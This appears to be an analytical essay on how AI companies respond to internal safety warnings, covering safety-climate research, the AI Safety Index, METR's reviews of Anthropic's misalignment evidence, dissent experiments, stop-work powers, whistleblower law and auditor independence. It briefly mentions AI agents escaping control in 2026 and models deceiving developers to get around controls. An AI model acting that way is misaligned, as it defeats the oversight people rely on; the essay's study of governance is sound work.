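Michael Christian and colleagues pooled earlier research in *Workplace Safety* (2009) and found that, of the factors they examined, a group's shared safety climate had the strongest link with accidents and injuries. But Beus and colleagues found that injuries predicted safety climate better than the reverse, so part of the link probably comes from injuries affecting the climate. The best predictor of injuries was how committed to safety employees thought their managers were.

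A correlation of −0.4 between survey scores and injuries would be high for this research, but it would account for only 16% of the variation in injuries. A poor score is therefore a reason to investigate a company, but not enough to judge whether a particular decision was reckless. Catastrophes at AI companies are too rare to test the questionnaire against, so researchers would have to check it against how people handle warnings.

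### Surveys of insiders

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns about AI, has come closest to such a survey. With Coventry University, it invites staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to answer anonymous questions about barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and which channels staff know about. It does not seem to have published any results or a sample size yet.

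Respondents don't have to name their employer. AIWI tries to keep out impostors through targeted recruitment, questions that only insiders should be able to answer, and checks for contradictory responses. But participants are volunteers, which could bias the results. If 20% of staff distrust their company's reporting channels and those people are twice as likely to take part, a third of respondents will express distrust. The survey could also understate distrust, since the most frightened employees may not dare to answer.

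*Call on AI Companies*, part of AIWI's campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, describes interviews with current and former insiders. Many did not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures, and another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal for using them. The interviews don't show how widespread such doubts are, but if many employees expect subtle consequences, a promise not to fire people for raising concerns won't reassure them much.

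*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves for fear of damaging their reputations. This resembles the self-censorship that Janis described, but "AI workers" is a much broader category than staff at frontier companies. Figures on silence are also easy to misread. Someone who has had ten concerns, with an 85% chance of raising each one, has about an 80% chance of having stayed quiet at least once.

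*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, probably the largest such survey so far, to find out whether public debate and companies' priorities reflected researchers' opinions. The survey is useful for learning what the field thinks about AI, but most researchers in the field have never had to tell a frontier company's executives that a launch should wait, so the large sample doesn't help show how those companies respond to safety warnings.

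### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison of the companies. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It used public documents, news reports and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains, though not every expert graded every domain. They were given 37 indicators, which they could weight as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades.

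| Company | Overall score (an A is 4.0) | Governance and accountability | Whistleblowing policy, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C− | 5.6 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 4.7 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | 0.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | 0.5 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 0.0 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 0.5 |

Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing: how public the policy is, how good it is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. The institute judged quality by scoring each policy on 29 points. The leading companies did well on protecting people who report breaches of a safety framework. None of the nine companies scored anything for measuring whether its reporting system works or for checking for retaliation after an investigation ends. Only Meta scored for training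 its staff to use the system.

The institute gave zero on any point for which it had no information, so the scores reward disclosure. If two companies each fully met 20 of the 29 points, but one disclosed all 20 and the other only 10, they would score 6.9 and 3.4 respectively. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company filled in the institute's questionnaire. Another is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now, which measures agreement with a policy more than how the company treats its staff.

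The indicator on reporting culture is the closest to safety climate. The institute's standard of good practice includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The institute's evidence lists no such survey for any company. The 70% standard is fairly weak for a danger that only one tester has noticed, because there could be a 30% chance that this tester is afraid to report it. If three testers noticed it and their fears were independent, the chance that all three would be afraid would fall to about 3%. But colleagues on one team probably share a manager and many of the same fears.

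Without surveys, the reviewers had to judge culture largely from public disputes. They thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had fallen short of their own policies. Meta, for example, obtained a ruling under which a former director faces a $50,000 fine each time she breaks a non-disparagement agreement. But many of the disputes concerned military contracts, sexual misconduct or other matters, not warnings about a model. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had no known disputes, and the reviewers disagreed about how to interpret that.

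The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture. The evidence also predates the Hugging Face incident and the dismissals at OpenAI in October. I would treat the index as a reasonable guide to what companies have promised and disclosed, but a poor guide to what happens when a tester reports a problem.

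### METR's reviews of Anthropic's evidence

An outsider can test for discounting more directly by reading the company's evidence and judging whether it supports the company's conclusion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that severe, pervasive misalignment in the company's models was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. (A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend.) Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low.

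In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

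A rating based only on the conclusion would leave out this disagreement. If the models are safe mainly because they are weak, that reason for thinking them safe will stop applying as they improve, whereas good safeguards might continue to work. The review is some evidence that Anthropic gave reassuring findings too much weight, though METR could have misjudged them instead.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they couldn't look for doubts that staff had left out. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part but did neither, and METR changed only minor points after Anthropic's feedback. A veto gives more reason to doubt favourable reviews than critical ones. If half of all reviews were critical and companies blocked 60% of those but no others, only about 29% of published reviews would be critical. This review is critical, so the veto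 is not much reason to doubt it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November and also drew on extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The two reviews covered different risks, so the contrast doesn't prove that wider access produces different findings. Neither shows whether a leader influenced Anthropic's judgment or compares Anthropic with another company.

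### Whether comparisons can isolate leadership

Suppose a researcher wanted to know whether companies with charismatic chief executives have lower safety ratings. With nine companies, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant. The true correlation would have to be about 0.8 for the researcher to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The researcher could also test many other traits, and if ten traits had no effect, there would be a 40% chance that at least one looked significant, assuming the tests were independent.

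A founder or co-founder leads each of the five best-known Western companies, so comparing them can't show what a hired chief executive would do differently. Their overall scores range from 0.65 to 2.66, so having a founder in charge doesn't by itself determine the rating.

Changes in a company's grade over time are a little more informative. xAI fell from a D to an F in the latest index under the same leader, Elon Musk, but it had also stopped answering the institute's questionnaire, so the fall may partly reflect lower disclosure. Meta rose from a D to a D+ after a leadership reshuffle, but Mark Zuckerberg remained chief executive, and the company had also published a fuller safety framework as legal deadlines approached.

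The index's reviewers say that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause. These companies have different owners, and their leaders have said quite different things about AI risk, so a shared cause is a more likely explanation than the personalities of four leaders. Competition is the most obvious candidate, but companies also copy each other's policies and may have learned similar lessons about rules that didn't work. Leaders could still affect how each company treats individual warnings.

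### A study that could do better

A better study would survey staff at several companies every six months and match their answers to a log of warnings and decisions. An independent research team would invite a random sample from each company's full staff list, with extra people from the evaluation, monitoring and on-call teams. The researchers would then know the response rate, which is unknown in an open survey of volunteers. They would also contact people who had recently left, so that a company's score wouldn't improve just because staff with doubts had gone.

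Some survey statements would have to be specific to AI companies. Employees could rate their agreement with "managers here change their plans when a test result is worrying", "people who delay a launch damage their careers", and "once the chief executive says a risk is under control, we stop looking into it". The last two would help to distinguish commercial pressure from deference to the chief executive.

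The log would record each warning before anyone knew how it turned out. The decision-maker would write down the probability of serious harm, the downsides of delay, the decision and the reasons for it. Outside specialists would later estimate the same probability from the same evidence, without knowing the company, the decision or the outcome. If the specialists raised their estimate from 1% to 9% after seeing the evidence, but the decision-maker only went from 1% to 4%, the decision-maker probably discounted the evidence. If the decision-maker also reached 9% but released the model anyway, the log would show that they accepted the risk.

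Researchers could also use the log to test whether staff defer to the chief executive, with real warnings instead of an invented test result. Staff would hear the chief executive's opinion before making their estimates for a randomly chosen half of the non-urgent warnings, and afterwards for the other half. If people discounted 50% of warnings after hearing the opinion and 30% before hearing it, the researchers would need about 190 warnings, or about 32 from each of six companies, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

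Researchers could also test the survey's value by checking whether teams with poor safety-climate scores discount more warnings. But some evaluation teams are so small that publishing their scores would identify people, so only the researchers could see those scores. Companies that expected a public ranking might also discourage staff from logging warnings. AIWI avoids that problem by not ranking companies, but this means the public can't learn from its survey which company handles warnings worst.

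Legal risk might be the hardest obstacle. A log showing that an executive put the probability of serious harm at 9% and went ahead would be very damaging in court, so a company's lawyers would probably advise against keeping one.

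## Measures that protect warnings, and evidence that they work

Without waiting for such a study, companies can change how they handle warnings by running release meetings differently, giving people outside the product teams the power to stop work, or letting outsiders check what they do. Psychologists have tested changes to meetings fairly well, because they can simulate a meeting in a laboratory. Most of the evidence on measures that would shift power comes from other industries.

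### Sincere and appointed dissenters

Janis recommended appointing a devil's advocate, a member who argues against the plan whatever they privately think. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth ran two experiments on this, which she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In one, participants in groups of four sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. They all favoured a low sum, but the replies they read were scripted, and sometimes another member argued for a high sum. The arguments were identical, but some participants believed that this member was sincere, and others that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Those who believed the dissent was sincere considered both sides, while those who believed it came from a devil's advocate thought of more arguments for the view they already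 held.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reported the other experiment, in which groups discussed a management problem. Only sincere dissent led people to propose more solutions. A devil's advocate didn't help even when the group knew that the advocate believed the arguments.

More thoughts and solutions don't guarantee a better decision. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) measured decisions directly in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, giving 116 groups of three a hidden profile task about choosing a pilot for an airline. When all three members favoured the same wrong candidate beforehand, 2 of 28 groups chose the best one. When members disagreed but nobody favoured the best candidate, 12 of 46 groups chose correctly, and when one member already favoured that candidate, 26 of 42 did. Groups whose members disagreed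 beforehand talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups whose members agreed.

The increase from 12 in 46 to 26 in 42 may partly reflect ability. The researchers could not assign people to favour the best candidate, and those who did so on their own, despite the misleading facts, may have been better judges.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite reviews in which appointing a devil's advocate improved decisions. But in *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), their experiment with 201 employees and managers, real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported the option they already preferred. Combining the two may work best. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009)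 found that groups were less inclined to persist with a losing course of action when members disagreed and one of them also played devil's advocate.

A company can look for a sincere dissenter, though it can't appoint one. If reviewers write down their estimates before a meeting, the chair can see who disagrees and ask that person to speak first. In an interview for Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that a majority gets its power from being unanimous, so even a mistaken challenger frees other people from its influence.

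Anthropic has tried something similar. In January 2024, Evan Hubinger announced a team there to find flaws in the company's own alignment techniques and evaluations. Its members are appointed critics, but a company can fill such a team with people who sincerely doubt the techniques.

### Premortems and crew training

In a premortem, people imagine that their project has already failed and explain why. A doubter can then describe a problem without seeming disloyal, because everyone has the same task. *The premortem* describes a 2010 experiment by Veinott and colleagues, in which 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. Imagining failure lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. The students who imagined failure also regained the most confidence once they had thought of solutions.

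Lower confidence in a plan is an improvement only if the plan deserves less confidence. People can invent a plausible failure for a safe model almost as easily as for a dangerous one, so the story is very weak evidence of danger, though it may suggest something to test. Advocates often cite a 1989 study as showing that the technique makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes, but the study didn't check whether the reasons people gave were correct.

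*Problems with Premortems* (2021) reports that imagining failure tended to make people blame things outside their control, such as bad luck, instead of their own mistakes. Staff at an AI company might imagine an unusually skilled attacker and leave out a tester's unanswered warning. An organiser could correct for this by asking for at least one story that begins with a warning the company has already received.

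Airlines train crews to challenge a captain. United Airlines began such training, now called crew resource management, in 1981, three years after one of its planes ran out of fuel near Portland while the captain was preoccupied with the landing gear. Junior crew members learn to state a danger plainly and to repeat it more forcefully if no one acts, and captains learn to ask for objections. In 2001, Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 evaluations of the training. They found that it generally improved attitudes and behaviour, but they could not establish that it prevented accidents.

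Hospitals have tested whether similar training reduces deaths and injuries. Julia Neily and colleagues (2010) studied surgery at 108 US veterans' hospitals. Annual deaths fell by 18% at the 74 hospitals that had introduced the training and by 7% at the other 34. The trained hospitals started with a higher death rate, so some of their extra improvement might have happened without the training. Peter Nielsen and colleagues (2007) ran a randomised trial at 15 maternity units and found that team training made no detectable difference to how often mothers and babies came to harm.

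Cockpit recordings suggest that failing to listen to warnings is a bigger problem than failing to voice them, so an AI company might gain more from training executives to listen than from training testers to object. No leading AI company is known to train release reviewers this way or to require premortems.

### The power to stop work

After *Columbia*, NASA gave its engineering and safety officials a line of authority separate from the shuttle programme. In June 2006 two of them, chief engineer Christopher Scolese and safety chief Bryan O'Connor, declined to recommend launching *Discovery* because foam could still come off parts of the fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. The flight was safe, which is weak evidence that he was right. But the objection reached the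 person with final authority, and he gave reasons for rejecting it.

Many oil companies let any worker stop a job. Everyone aboard the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had that power in April 2010. When a pressure test gave abnormal readings, nobody stopped the job, because the people running the test settled on a harmless explanation and thought they had sealed the well. The well blew out that evening, and the explosion killed 11 people.

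OpenAI now has two versions of this measure. Its safety committee can halt a release, and a severe alert triggers the automatic pause. The pause would be more useful in a case like the Deepwater Horizon, because it applies even when nobody feels alarmed.

Barkett and colleagues want AI companies to go further and create safety departments that can halt a deployment and that managers under pressure to ship can't overrule. They also want companies to answer every safety objection in writing and send it to someone outside that management chain. They base these proposals on past disasters and don't test them.

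The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already has a procedure like this for its staff. A panel reviews a formal disagreement, and a senior manager issues a written decision. It is unclear whether this leads to better decisions. Leon Ray's memos about the shuttle's booster joints went unanswered, which a duty to reply would at least have prevented.

Written answers to staff concerns might also have mattered at OpenAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a September 2026 New York Times report that the company ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in. Company emails showed executives calling for faster model testing, and the testing then went ahead without appropriate security checks. If this is right, haste contributed more to the incident than OpenAI's own accounts suggest. An executive who had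 to explain in writing why the concerns could wait might have taken them more seriously, and investigators would now have that explanation.

### Reporting and recognizing near misses

In December 1974 a TWA plane hit a mountain while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it. The US government then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots report mistakes in confidence, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if they report it within ten days.

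People don't learn much from near misses that they see as successes. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines had fewer accidents after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but did not improve after those in which it wasn't. So a reporting system also needs someone to work out how each event could have ended.

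Dillon, Tinsley, Madsen and NASA's Edward Rogers found in *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* (2016) that people were more likely to recognise a near miss when the organisation stressed the importance of the project and put safety ahead of other goals. This is encouraging because managers can quite easily change what they emphasise, but recognising a near miss is only the first step towards preventing an accident. AI companies already tell staff that their work is extremely important, so they would probably gain more from emphasising that safety comes before other goals.

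California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. But most of the law's definition of such incidents covers only events that cause death, injury or a larger catastrophe. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company could therefore have no duty to report an escape like the one in July 2026, which injured nobody, unless it met that exception.

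### Whistleblower law

SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers. A 2019 European Union directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and since 2 August 2026 it has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act.

| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the law protects | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff |
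| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of EU law |
| Whom they can tell | The attorney general, federal authorities, and people in the company with authority over them or power to investigate | The company, public authorities and, under some conditions, the public |
| What happens in court | If the report contributed to a punishment, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway | The employer must prove that it had other grounds |

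California also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous reporting channel and to update their directors every quarter. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. An employee who puts the chance of such an event at 2% can't be sure that a court would call the danger substantial. European law has a different gap, because a model can be dangerous without breaking any rule.

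Neither law clearly covers the conduct behind the disputed dismissals at OpenAI. California's SB 53 does not list METR or Redwood Research as recipients, so sharing a concern with them would not by itself be protected. The three employees might still have a claim if they had raised a catastrophic danger with a manager and could show that doing so contributed to their dismissal.

Legal protection alone may also be too weak an incentive to report. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, covers 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, but only 14% elsewhere. Other differences between healthcare and the rest may explain some of the gap, and a fraud is easier to prove than a risk. Still, SB 53 offers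 no reward to employees who report, even though they may give up millions of dollars in shares by doing so.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump, who called it "morally binding". *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary, and Duball notes that the White House announced no means of enforcing them. The text, quoted in *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026), calls for internal controls on models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

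The companies later agreed to dates. Each should form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Each should also have minimum standards for the controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting, by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no set date to finish, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

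As Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could agree to leave out the most serious risks, or check controls that its own firm had designed. Desai runs a company that sells audits of AI systems, so she would benefit from stricter qualifications.

There is good evidence that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories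 then polluted less. Under the accord, the AI companies hire their own auditors, as factories did under Gujarat's old system.

The auditors also have a narrow task, which is to assess whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". OpenAI's security alert in June 2026 worked, but staff let the test continue. An auditor who checked only whether the alert worked would have found no fault. To find discounted warnings, auditors would have to sample alerts and objections and check what people decided about each.

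### Stopping for false alarms

All these measures produce more interruptions, most of them for harmless models. The stopping rule can help decide who should be able to interrupt what. With the values used earlier, a long delay is worthwhile only when the probability of serious harm is above 1%. A pause of a few hours might cost a hundredth as much, which would make it worthwhile at any probability above 0.01%. So it makes sense to let any responder pause a test for an afternoon, but to require more evidence to postpone a release.

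Too many alarms can also make people less safe. Suppose a monitoring system catches 70% of real problems, and staff investigate 90% of its alerts properly. Engineers then make it sensitive enough to catch 95%, but it produces ten times as many alerts and staff properly investigate only 40% of them. The company now finds 38% of real problems instead of 63%. The Deepwater Horizon's chief electronics technician testified that managers had kept the rig's general alarm from sounding automatically because they didn't want false alarms to wake people at night.

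An independent safety department can have the opposite bias to a product team. Its staff would get the blame for a disaster but little credit for allowing a safe release, so they may block too many releases. A company could check for this by recording how often further testing confirms the department's objections, though a low rate would be acceptable where the possible harm is very large.

### Whether a company can install a safety culture

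In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) doubt that isolated measures can make AI safe. They think safety depends on how people, incentives, organisations and technology interact, and that accidents can happen even when every part works as intended. They cite Boeing, which argued to regulators that MCAS had already worked on a military tanker, although the version on the 737 MAX differed in important ways. They call model-focused auditing and documentation "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals". Their recommendations include senior positions for safety staff, honest self-criticism after near misses, and rewards for "curmudgeons" who habitually look for faults.

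The objection is strongest against copying a procedure without the conditions that made it work. The veterans' hospitals, for example, spent two months preparing for their training and received a year of follow-up coaching. But the objection doesn't mean companies should wait for a better culture before changing anything. The experiment in Gujarat changed how auditors were paid and assigned, and their honesty improved without anyone trying to change their values. Kroll and colleagues' recommendations are no better validated for AI companies than the audits they criticise.

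David Manheim, who has argued for building a safety culture in AI, thinks that audits and standards turn into box-ticking where people don't care about safety, but help where they do. He says AI companies may find such a culture hard to build because their staff disagree about what the risks are, and because the worst risks are rare, lie in the future and fall mostly on other people. Airline crews, by contrast, share the danger with their passengers and practise for it with drills and checklists. His suggestions include red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, and hiring people who care about safety culture. The agents' escapes in 2026 have weakened one of the obstacles he describes by giving companies real incidents to practise on.

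### When staff agree with the leader

Most of these measures help people who already have doubts. Several would not help if devotion to a leader has removed those doubts.

| Measure | If some staff have doubts | If staff sincerely agree with the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for dissenters | The doubts reach the meeting | The search finds nobody, and an appointed advocate may harden opinions |
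| Premortem | Doubters have an excuse to speak | People may still think of a danger they had overlooked |
| Crew training | Doubters speak more clearly | Little effect, unless the leader learns to ask better questions |
| Power to stop work | Somebody may use it | Only an automatic rule stops the work |
| Written answers | Managers must give reasons | There are no objections to answer |
| Near-miss reporting | Staff report more events | Automatic logs record events, but staff may call them successes |
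| Whistleblower law | Reporting is less risky | Nobody reports |
| Outside audit | Auditors can interview the doubters | Auditors can still examine the evidence themselves |

Automatic pauses and outside reviews therefore deserve priority if loyalty is the main worry. But an automatic rule works only if somebody foresaw the danger, and a loyal staff could loosen it later. Outside reviewers help only if they make different mistakes from the staff. Suppose a company's staff and its outside reviewers each miss 30% of serious problems. If their mistakes are independent, only 9% of the problems get past both groups. If the reviewers share the staff's assumptions and overlook two thirds of what the staff overlooked, 20% get past both.

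METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and many evaluators know the people whose models they test. These connections help them understand the evidence, and haven't stopped METR from criticising evidence from Anthropic. But a company that wants to guard against its own enthusiasm should also hire some reviewers who have never found its leader inspiring.
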